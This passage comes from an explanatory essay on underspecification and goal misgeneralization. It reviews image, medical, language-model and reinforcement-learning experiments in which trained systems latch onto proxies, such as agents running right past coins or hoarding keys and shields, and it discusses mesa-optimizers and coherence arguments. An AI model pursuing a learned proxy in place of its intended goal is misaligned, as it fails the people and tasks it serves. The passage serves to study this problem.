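In one case they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. On photographs held back from training, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. On a set of pictures showing familiar objects in unusual settings, two copies gave different answers about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

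Chance accounts for a difference of only a few points between copies, while every copy lost more than fifty. Some of that loss is probably unavoidable, because pixelation destroys information, and some must come from inductive biases that all the copies share. A larger model trained on far more images got 55.5% of the pixelated pictures right. Its runs varied less than ResNet-50's on those pictures but more on pictures with low contrast, so scale improved accuracy without settling which rule the model learned. D'Amour and colleagues note that changing the seed reveals only part of what training leaves open, since designers make many other arbitrary choices.

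Their kidney case involves a proxy that is easier to recognize. The system predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. These records cover both physiology, such as blood test results, and hospital routine, such as when staff took the blood. Most patients have their creatinine (a sign of how well the kidneys work) measured in the morning. Patients who need closer watching have extra tests at other times, so a test at an odd hour is associated with higher risk.

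The researchers trained fifteen versions, with five seeds for each of three network designs. On a measure of how well the predictions pick out real cases, all fifteen scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on held-back patients. The scores fell and spread out when the researchers shifted the times in the records and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. In a closer comparison of two versions that differed only in their seed, one reacted far more strongly to the changes, and most of the decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other. In a preliminary experiment, a version that never saw the time of day did just as well on held-back patients, so good scores didn't require using it. A hospital that chose among such versions by their held-back scores could not tell from those scores how much the chosen version relied on the ward timetable.

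The language experiments gave a similar result. D'Amour and colleagues trained a hundred versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are, and all matched human judgements about equally well. The researchers then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to a sentence about a man or to one about a woman, and did the same for many other professions. In some versions these leanings followed the real share of women in each profession fairly closely (a correlation of 0.7), and in others only loosely (0.3).

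This is good evidence that real learners face the choice illustrated by the sixteen tomato rules, and that chance sometimes determines the outcome. It is weaker evidence for claim B. The researchers found underspecification in every application they studied, but they chose stress tests for weaknesses people already suspected.

### When the examples favour the wrong rule

In medical imaging the problem can be worse, because a proxy may do better on the training data than the intended rule. Doctors often draw on the skin around a mole that worries them. In 2019 Winkler and colleagues reported that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on this surgical ink. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the doctor who made the mark may have known things that the photograph does not show. A rule that uses the ink can therefore beat any rule that looks only at the skin, both in training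 and on held-back images, even if every label is correct. Changing the random seed or collecting more photographs of the same kind won't help. In the greenhouse, ripeness and height fit the June data equally well, but here the wrong rule fits better than the intended one. It then fails on patients whom no doctor has examined yet.

Treatment for a collapsed lung usually includes a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier team tested a network on images with and without drains. The score was the chance that the network would rank a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random patient without one, so guessing would give 0.5. The network scored 0.940 on images with drains, where doctors had already diagnosed the collapsed lung, and 0.770 on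 images without them.

Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a model that learned from both X-rays and medical text. They trained a small classifier on top of it and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. This may be progress, but it is hard to tell, because the model was still more confident about images with drains, and the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung came from another network. When they inspected five of those images by eye, they found drains in three that the network had labelled as drain-free.

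The best recent evidence comes from pathology. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, which leaves a signature on every slide. This signature corresponds to the weather in the tank story, but here the evidence is public. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 pathology foundation models across 34 medical centres and found robustness problems in all of them. These models are large networks that turn an image of tissue into a list of numbers, called features, on which others can train a classifier for a particular disease. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, the features revealed a slide's hospital of origin with 88–98% accuracy. One classifier confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital the classifier had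 linked with healthy tissue.

The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that being able to identify the hospital from a model's features doesn't prove that a classifier uses that information. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) supports this with the finding that the features of a model trained on ordinary photographs also revealed the hospital with 91% accuracy.

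So the researchers also tested whether classifiers rely on which hospital a sample came from. They trained simple classifiers on datasets with increasingly strong correlations between hospital and diagnosis, and measured how much their performance fell. It fell most with foundation models that tended to represent tissue from the same hospital as more alike than tissue with the same diagnosis. Seven of the 20 models did this for the typical sample in one tumour dataset. The experiment shows that classifiers will use the hospital when it predicts the label. It doesn't show how often the hospital predicts the label in real collections, because the researchers built that correlation into the training data.

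Developers can reduce the problem once they know about it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) reported that extra training made every model tested more robust to differences between hospitals, with little loss in their ability to tell tissue types apart. But someone first has to suspect that the stain or scanner is affecting the model. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot find a proxy that nobody has thought to label.

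### Copying the driver

The problem also appears in imitation learning, which looks safer than classification because the expert demonstrates the behaviour itself. The learner trains to predict the expert's action from what the expert could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) describes a driver who brakes because a pedestrian steps into the road. Braking switches on a dashboard light. If the camera films the dashboard as well as the road, the imitator can predict braking from the light, and so learn to brake in response to a sign of braking instead of its cause.

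Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes for 20 of them in a row, and the brake light comes on one frame after the braking starts and goes off one frame after it stops. The rule "brake if the light is on" misses the first braking frame and brakes one frame too long at the end, so it gets 998 of the 1,000 frames right, or 99.8%. A rule that watches for pedestrians could easily do worse, because pedestrians are hard to spot. But when an imitator that has learned the light rule drives the car, it starts with the light off, so it never brakes and the light never comes on. Taping over the light would make it a better driver, even though it would have less information.

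De Haan and colleagues proposed a two-stage solution. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the first stage trains policies for many different guesses about which inputs cause the expert's actions, and the second uses targeted interventions to find the right guess. They found signs of the problem in natural settings but tested the solution only in simpler, artificial ones.

The problem can arise without the light. An imitator that sees several past frames can often infer the driver's last action, and it may learn to repeat that action because doing so is usually correct. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this "copycat" behaviour as a widespread form of causal confusion. Recent robotics papers still treat the problem as unsolved. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup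 always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works until somebody moves one of them. *GABRIL* (2025) tries to fix this by recording where the human demonstrator looks, which the actions alone do not show.

People sometimes confuse this with an older problem in imitation, the way small errors build up. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed that problem in 2010. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake on one step in a thousand, in situations like those the expert met, and the task takes 100 steps. If each mistake stood alone, one would expect 0.1 mistakes per attempt. But a mistake can take the imitator somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to follow. In the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. The first mistake comes at any given step with a probability of at most 0.001, so the expected number of mistakes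 can reach

0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) ≈ 5.

In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows roughly with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the mistakes.

Errors can build up in this way even if the imitator has learned the right rule and only slips occasionally. In causal confusion, the imitator may follow its rule perfectly, but the rule depends on the wrong thing. The two problems can combine, as in the car example. An imitator that brakes for pedestrians may miss one in the first frame and brake in the next, but one that relies on the light loses its only cue by failing to brake, so it fails to brake in the other nineteen frames as well. Having the expert demonstrate how to recover from slips helps against the build-up of errors, but it helps against causal confusion only if the new demonstrations show the light or the pedestrian without the other.

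Learning from human preferences doesn't avoid the problem either. *Causal Machine Learning* describes experiments on three robot tasks that trained a reward function on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Even with many comparisons, the learned reward could depend on features that were only correlated with what people wanted.

### "What's 6?"

A language model can make the same kind of mistake without any further training. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt with ten example dialogues. In each one, a user asks the computer to evaluate an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6, and the computer asks for the value of each letter before giving the answer. The researchers did not adjust the model's parameters or use reinforcement learning, so everything Gopher learned about this task came from the prompt.

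All ten expressions had exactly two unknowns, so several rules fit the dialogues. The computer might ask about every unknown and then answer, always ask two questions, or ask about the unknowns but always ask at least one question before answering. Gopher behaved correctly with one unknown or three, so it had not learned to always ask two questions. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the correct answer, 8, after the user answered "6". It asked this even though the prompt also included an explicit instruction to give the value once all the variables were known.

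Gopher is an old model, and Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce this kind of failure, so the dialogue is weak evidence of how often it happens. But it does show that underdetermination can occur without a reward or a goal, as do the kidney predictors and the braking imitator. Claim A therefore holds for learners that nobody would call maximizers.

Claim C needs more than this. Shah and colleagues count shortcuts in image classification as goal misgeneralization, and they list "detect hospital" as the misgeneralized goal of a pneumonia classifier. Their definition allows this because it requires only that the system's behaviour amount to performing some task well, not that the system represent a goal or want anything. Still, "goal" seems a stretch for a classifier, which returns a label and stops. If a doctor ignores the label, the classifier will not try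 another way to get the patient treated. Gopher comes a little closer, since it carries on a short exchange and does its arithmetic correctly, but the only harm to the user is one pointless question. Shah and colleagues argue that the greater danger comes from systems that stay coherent and competent while they pursue the wrong thing. That can be seen over hundreds of steps only in agents that act, such as those trained to play games.

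## What did simple agents do when correct training rewards met new situations?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. In most of this research, the agent plays a simple video game. It starts out acting more or less at random, and over millions of steps a training algorithm adjusts its neural network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The resulting way of choosing actions is called a policy. Researchers usually test the agent by putting it in new situations without adjusting the network any further, so a low reward no longer changes the policy.

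*Reward misspecification* happens when designers get the reward wrong, so that an agent scores highly for something they didn't want. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct and would stay correct in the new situation, but the agent pursues something else there and scores badly.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization and proposed two conditions they consider necessary for it. First, the training must be varied enough to give the agent robust skills. An agent that practises on a few levels of a game tends to memorize a sequence of moves and becomes incompetent when something changes, a failure called *capability misgeneralization*. Second, there must be a proxy that is correlated with the reward in training but not later. The agent earned high rewards in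 training, so whatever it was pursuing must have been correlated with the reward there.

Both conditions are easy to meet, because nearly every real task needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Even when both are met, the agent may still learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn a proxy instead if the proxy is easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or because the agent comes across it more often than the thing that earns the reward.

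The first condition implies that better training in skills can make this failure possible in an agent that was previously only clumsy. Recent language-model agents show signs of this too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spurious Tool Use* that such agents formed a false association between a cue and a tool only if they had already learned to use the tool well.

### The coin and the cheese

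In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 program-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach.

In the new levels, the agent got past the obstacles and enemies and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin on the way. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward in training, just as "pick low fruit" and "pick ripe fruit" had in June. Other descriptions, such as "go to the wall", would also fit, but when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right. The behaviour was consistent across several random seeds, so here the learner was biased towards the proxy, "go right".

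Because an agent running to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, the researchers worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agent missed the coin less often than that, even though it had never encountered one away from the wall, so the coin may still have influenced its behavior. Shah and colleagues found no such influence when they repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with a memory. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible.

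Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels made the agent miss the coin far less often in the test, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues instead varied how much of the level the coin could appear in. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

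This seems to support the proposal to train on good examples, since a few examples of the right kind produced most of the improvement. The results from the next game were less encouraging. The agent was a mouse in a maze, rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

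The researchers then trained several agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around that corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. Agents trained with a larger region did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But the mouse kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers. One likely reason is that an imperfect proxy can still be useful. If the cheese is always near the corner, a mouse loses little by heading there first.

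### How many corrective examples does it take?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built their own versions of the corner maze and two other tasks. They varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They also trained some agents on no such levels and others on only such levels.

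With standard training, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a second maze, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the mouse could learn to go to the dish instead of the cheese. Moving the cheese off the dish in about 1% of levels was enough to prevent this. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish maze. Langosco and colleagues had not tried any share of such levels between zero and 2% in CoinRun, so their result doesn't show how small a share would still prevent the failure.

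The training program kept generating new levels, so even if the two goals disagreed in only 1% of them, the mouse got regular corrections. That may still not be enough, because reinforcement learning selects for a high average reward, so a rule that makes rare mistakes can survive. If a level is worth at most 1 point and the goals disagree in 1% of levels, a policy that perfectly follows the proxy scores within 0.01 of the best possible average. Training is never perfect, and a run that ends that close to the best may have learned exactly this policy.

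Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. They note that the proof shows only what is possible, because it leaves out the learner's inductive bias. Their experiments give some evidence about the effect of that bias, and the range from 1% to 10% suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the task.

### The yellow line

In the coin and corner experiments, the proxy was a place. Langosco and colleagues also tried a maze in which the proxy was part of the object's appearance. The agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, which was in a random place each time. The test maze contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials (leaving out those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem).

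If the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, it went after the wrong thing, but if they wanted it to seek yellow objects, it did what they intended. The training rewards were equally correct for both goals.

The 89% is also less solid than it looks. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the software shrinks the picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In the process, the line disappeared altogether about half of the time, and the gem only about 20% of the time. Suppose an agent liked both objects equally, went to whichever one it could see, and chose at random if it could see both or neither. It would pick the gem in

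50% + ½ · (80% − 50%) = 65%

of the trials. The real agent's 89% is well above this, so it probably did lean towards yellow, but part of the apparent preference may be an effect of what it could see.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze without this problem. It was small enough that an agent could train in 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as the original agent had, although several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Nearly all the agents still navigated well.

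The proposed explanation is that the agents relied on individual colour channels, rather than choosing between colour and shape as people understand them. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line shows up in two of the grids, and the agent can learn to find it in either. An agent that relies on the red grid cannot see a green line properly, and goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green grid can see both objects, and may then go by shape. Which grid an agent relies on is arbitrary and can change with the random seed.

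This explains much of the variation, but not all of it. In a version with plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines explained a little over half of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on black, which shows up only in the red grid, and expected them all to behave alike. Instead, the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

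Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Testing only a handful of agents would probably have missed it. So the random seed affects agents much as it affected the image classifiers and kidney predictors, but here it can produce an agent that travels efficiently to a different object.

### Keys, shields and trees

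Some proxies are things that an agent needs in order to earn its reward. In the keys-and-chests game, the agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and opens chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The number of chests it can open is therefore

min(number of keys, number of chests).

Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In a training maze with 5 keys and 10 chests, for example, each key opens one more chest, so the agent gets the most reward by collecting every key. In a test maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, a sixth key has no chest left to open, and fetching it only delays the reward.

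The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it even went after the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them while chests stayed closed. The researchers suggest that it learned to value keys because, in training, it found them more often than it earned rewards. In this game, collecting keys was never a perfect proxy for reward, since a key alone earned nothing even in training. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game, the problem again persisted until about 10% of the training levels had more keys than chests.

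In the coin, maze and key experiments, the researchers changed the situation between training and testing, but Shah and colleagues describe a case in which the agent itself changed it. They trained an agent to collect apples on a 14 × 14 grid while five monsters chased it. The agent received +1 for each apple and −1 for each encounter with a monster. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward, but if a monster ran into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappeared. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone.

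The agent trained in episodes of 25 steps. Monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. The researchers then tested it in episodes of 200 steps. After about 25 steps, it had often destroyed every monster and nothing could hurt it, but it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained in 200-step episodes from the start collected fewer shields and more apples, and an agent trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

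The failure was partial, because the agent still collected some apples. Its training had also included relevant evidence, since apples had always earned a reward and shields never had. But it had hardly ever encountered a grid without monsters, a situation it created through its own success. A developer who tested it for 25 steps at a time would have been unlikely to notice the failure.

Another agent in the same paper did more damage. It earned +1 for each tree it cut down on a grid with room for ten, and new trees appeared faster when more were standing. The chance of a new tree, calculated from Shah and colleagues' formula, is about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The agent kept learning in the same forest throughout, so there was no separate test.

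Early on, the agent was so bad at cutting trees that getting faster always increased its reward. It kept getting faster until it had completely cleared most of its forests, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually a few trees grew back, and the agent learned to leave them alone when they were scarce. In a version where trees could not regrow from bare ground, the agent drove them extinct, and nothing it learned afterward could bring them back.

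Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization, because until the collapse both "cut as fast as possible" and "cut sustainably" fitted the agent's experience. One could also say that the agent had not finished learning. Either way, the example bears on claim C, which depends partly on whether correction comes in time. The feedback was correct and the agent could learn from it, but the feedback that distinguished the two goals came only after the trees were gone.

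### The misleading partner

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained an agent to learn from others. The agent moved through a three-dimensional landscape and had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it did not know at the start. Each correct visit earned a reward and each wrong one a penalty. In many episodes, a partner controlled by a simple program visited the spheres in the correct order but disappeared at some point, so the agent had to remember the route.

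The agent became very good at following its partner. In one test, two routes through the spheres were equally good, and the partner demonstrated one of them. Over 1,000 trials, the agent went in the demonstrated direction every time it completed a circuit. It could also follow partners whose movements were partly random, though its training had included none.

Shah and colleagues gave this agent a partner that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent kept following it, collected repeated penalties, and scored far below an agent that moved at random. It received its most recent reward as an input at every step, so it had the information it needed to recognize the mistake. Ideally, it would have stopped following the partner after the first penalty and looked for the right order by itself.

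The researchers also turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the edge of the landscape and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure, but it did not collect penalties at every sphere. An agent that wandered at random or stood still would usually score about 0 or 1, while one that skilfully followed a bad guide got a large negative score.

Bhoopchand and colleagues had already noticed this problem in their own test, where the agent kept repeating a wrong route even after its partner had gone. They called this "unsurprising" because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. During that training, a penalty had never given the agent a reason to distrust its partner.

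Their paper also shows that the agent depended on its partner partly because of how they trained it. In an early experiment on a small, flat landscape, an agent first learned to follow the partner, then to remember the route, and finally to work out the order on its own by trial and error. The researchers wanted an agent that learned from others, so in later experiments they made the landscape harder as the agent improved, and it no longer reached the last stage. They never rewarded following itself, but it was the skill they hoped for. The agent failed because it learned to follow the partner whether or not the partner was right.

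### Built to fail

Shah and colleagues call the partner case an example "in the wild" because nobody had designed the agent to go wrong. Many of their other examples, such as the "What's 6?" dialogue, were designed to produce the failure. So were the coin, maze and key experiments, for which Langosco and colleagues altered games that others had made to test generalization, so that a proxy would fit the training levels but fail in the test. Such experiments show that the failure can happen in agents with real skills.

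The experiments also provide limited evidence about claim B. When the proxy was perfect in training and easy to learn, the CoinRun agents adopted it repeatedly across different random seeds, so occasional bad luck does not explain the result. The experiments cannot show how often ordinary training contains such a proxy, because the researchers put the proxies there. To find out, Shah and colleagues suggest listing the features that happened to stay the same throughout training, varying each of them in a test, and counting how many of the changes cause the agent to pursue the wrong goal.

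Nobody has yet done that count for agents in general, but *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies more systematically what agents pursue outside their training. Brown and Young trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach objects, each with a particular shape and colour. They then placed every agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first. Some of the objects had shapes or colours that no agent had been trained to reach.

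Training had rewarded each agent for reaching only one or two kinds of object, but its choices between the others were mostly consistent. Brown and Young tested this on the 108 agents that had trained without a distracting second object. For each agent, they used some of its choices to give each object a score, then used the scores to predict which object it would choose more often in pairs they had held back. They were right about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

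In the second maze, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of what the yellow gem had suggested in the first. Brown and Young attribute this to the type of network they used, which earlier research had found to favour shape. But the networks in the yellow-gem experiments were of the same broad type, so the details of the images and the training must matter too.

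Most of the 108 agents had trained in two stages, first to reach one object and then another. After the second stage, they still favoured features of the first object, even when the second object did not share them. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the agents learned to value the second object's other feature less than they otherwise would have. Swapping the order of the stages could noticeably change the result, so an agent's behaviour in the second stage alone poorly predicted what it would pursue elsewhere.

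Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history with a fairly simple mathematical model. Even when they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it made good predictions about agents with two. This is encouraging for predicting which proxy an agent will adopt, but the study covers only one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. They also trained only one agent for each training history, and with the yellow-line agents, a new seed alone could reverse a preference.

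## Were these agents maximizers, and what would maximizing add?

A mouse that runs through a maze to an empty corner seems to want to be in the corner. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that researchers typically present such failures, known as goal misgeneralization, as a mismatch between the utility function the system learned and the one people intended. If that is right, the agents in the coin, maze and key experiments were all maximizers with the wrong utility function, and anyone who doubts that real AI systems maximize anything could disregard those experiments. Whether it is right depends on what "maximizer" means, and people use the word in several ways.

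### Three senses of "maximizer"

Sometimes "maximizing" refers to the training. Reinforcement learning pushes up an agent's average reward, and all the game-playing agents were trained this way. But the trained network may contain nothing that represents reward. In the tests, the CoinRun agent ran to the right whether or not this earned any reward. Langosco and colleagues cite a 2010 observation by Singh and others that an agent with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward if it trains on a proxy reward instead. So a process that pushes up reward can favour a policy that pursues something else.

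The word can also refer to how the trained network works inside. A chess program considers possible moves, estimates how good each resulting position would be, and plays the move with the best estimate. A network might learn to do something similar without anyone programming it to. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained system that searches among options for the one that best meets an internal objective. The maximizing step in "Magical Categories" also involves a maximizer of this kind, but one that somebody builds on purpose.

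Finally, "maximizer" can simply describe how an agent behaves. An observer who sees the mouse take the shortest route to the corner can say that it acts as if it were maximizing its chances of getting there, without implying anything about how the network works inside. Similarly, a physicist can describe a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl as minimizing its energy, even though the marble does not compare resting places.

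### Why the outside description is too easy

Without further limits, the outside description fits everything. Take the tomato robot with the rule "pick whatever hangs low", and imagine a list of every possible history *h* of what it observes and does. Now define

U(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one the rule prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

The robot guarantees itself a utility of 1 by following its rule, and no other way of acting could do better, which makes it a perfect expected-utility maximizer. The same is true of a robot that picks only ripe fruit and of one that only twitches. Because any behaviour maximizes some utility function, calling a system a maximizer in this sense doesn't help predict what it will do.

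This weakens *coherence arguments*, a well-known family of arguments for expecting advanced AI to be a maximizer in a more dangerous sense. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one they prefer. Starting with tea, they pay a penny to swap it for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to get back to tea. They now have the drink they started with and three fewer pennies. According to these arguments, an intelligent agent would avoid such losses, and an agent whose preferences are consistent enough to avoid them chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

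But that function could be the one just defined for the tomato robot. If an agent can care about whole histories, even the three swaps need not be a loss, because it may like histories with three swaps in them. The swaps are clearly a mistake only if the agent cares about what it has at the end. To conclude that a coherent machine will steer the world towards some outcome, we have to assume that it cares about outcomes.

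Rohin Shah, later the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, was a prominent critic of the inference from coherence to goals. Grace (2021) set out to answer him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, which claims that there is a pressure toward such behavior. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) pointed out that this pressure has a finite strength that nobody has measured, and that an agent that tries to make its preferences coherent may not succeed. For example, an agent might rank apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences still run in a circle.

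Training gives a better reason to expect systems that care about outcomes. If trainers score a system on its results, a policy that goes in circles scores lower than one that makes progress, so training will tend to remove it. The strength of this effect is an empirical question, so it makes sense to look at what training produced.

### The agent that walked past its own highest value

Langosco and colleagues trained their game-playing agents with an *actor-critic* method. One part of the network, the actor, chooses the moves. Another part, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which of the actor's moves become more likely. After training, the actor chooses moves without using the critic.

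The critic is the best candidate for a scale of value in the CoinRun agent. The researchers compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also analyzed which parts of an image most affected the estimate, and this analysis highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

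They then compared these estimates with what the agent did when it could pass through the end wall. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been throughout training. An agent maximizing this estimate would have stopped there, or turned back after going too far. The CoinRun agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

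The actor and the critic had learned different proxies, even though they share the layers that process the picture. The critic assigned higher value to being at the wall, while the actor moved right. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's behaviour a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

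This rules out the most obvious way the agent could have been a maximizer, which is by looking for the moves with the highest value on the one scale that its training explicitly built. The actor could still contain a small search for the rightmost point, but the experiment gives no sign of one, and a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would explain the same behaviour.

### One mouse, two destinations

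Another reason a system might not be a maximizer of any simple kind is that it has no single goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the mouse networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes, went to the corner in others, and reached neither in others.

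Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time on held-back mazes, which removes a little over a third of the guesser's mistakes. It used only three features of each maze:

- the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese
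- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese

The mouse's choices were therefore at least partly systematic. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict them even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. That would be odd for a planner that wanted cheese and disliked walking, since cheese behind a wall can look close but be a long walk away. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese helps trigger the pursuit.

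The researchers also looked inside the network, which about halfway through represents the maze as 128 grids of numbers, called channels. In eleven of these, the high values followed the position of the cheese. The researchers overwrote these eleven channels with values from another maze. If the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. Raising a single number, out of 32,768 at that stage, was often enough to send the mouse to a different part of the maze. This did not always work, because the mouse sometimes ignored the place they had marked, just as it sometimes ignored the real cheese.

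This finding is the closest anyone came in these experiments to identifying a goal inside a network. The network keeps a record of a target, and its moves depend on that record. But a system can steer towards a marked spot without comparing routes, so the finding doesn't show that the mouse is a mesa-optimizer.

One could still describe the mouse as maximizing a single score, with points added for cheese and for the corner and subtracted for distance, like the weights in Alice's flight assistant. The data can't rule this out, because some score always fits. But the results do count against a short description such as "it wants to be in the corner", which would have led a developer to predict the wrong destination in most of the mazes where the mouse had to choose.

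### Agents and devices

By Langosco and colleagues' definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal only if it earns little reward in the new situation and its behavior is goal-directed. They judge goal-directedness with a formal test, which Laurent Orseau and others proposed in 2018, of whether the policy looks more like an "agent" that pursues a reward or a "device" that follows a fixed rule. One could object that if only agents can pass this test, perhaps every case of goal misgeneralization involves a maximizer by definition.

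The test starts from a trajectory τ, which is a record of where something went and what it did. It then calculates how probable that trajectory would be under each of two mixtures of explanations:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | *R*) · w(*R*)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | *d*) · v(*d*)

The agent mixture sums over possible rewards *R*, and p(τ | *R*) is the probability that something pursuing *R* would produce this trajectory. The device mixture sums over fixed rules *d* for turning observations into moves. The weights w and v are how plausible each reward or rule was before anyone saw the trajectory. If p_agent is greater than p_device on average, the policy counts as goal-directed.

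Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid, where each possible reward was for being at a particular square. A device could see only what was directly in front of it, such as a wall or an empty square. The researchers wrote four scripts to imitate different ways of generalizing, rather than using trained networks. They then calculated the results for each script.

| What the script does | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of "agent" |
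|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Takes the shortest path to the usual place, although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
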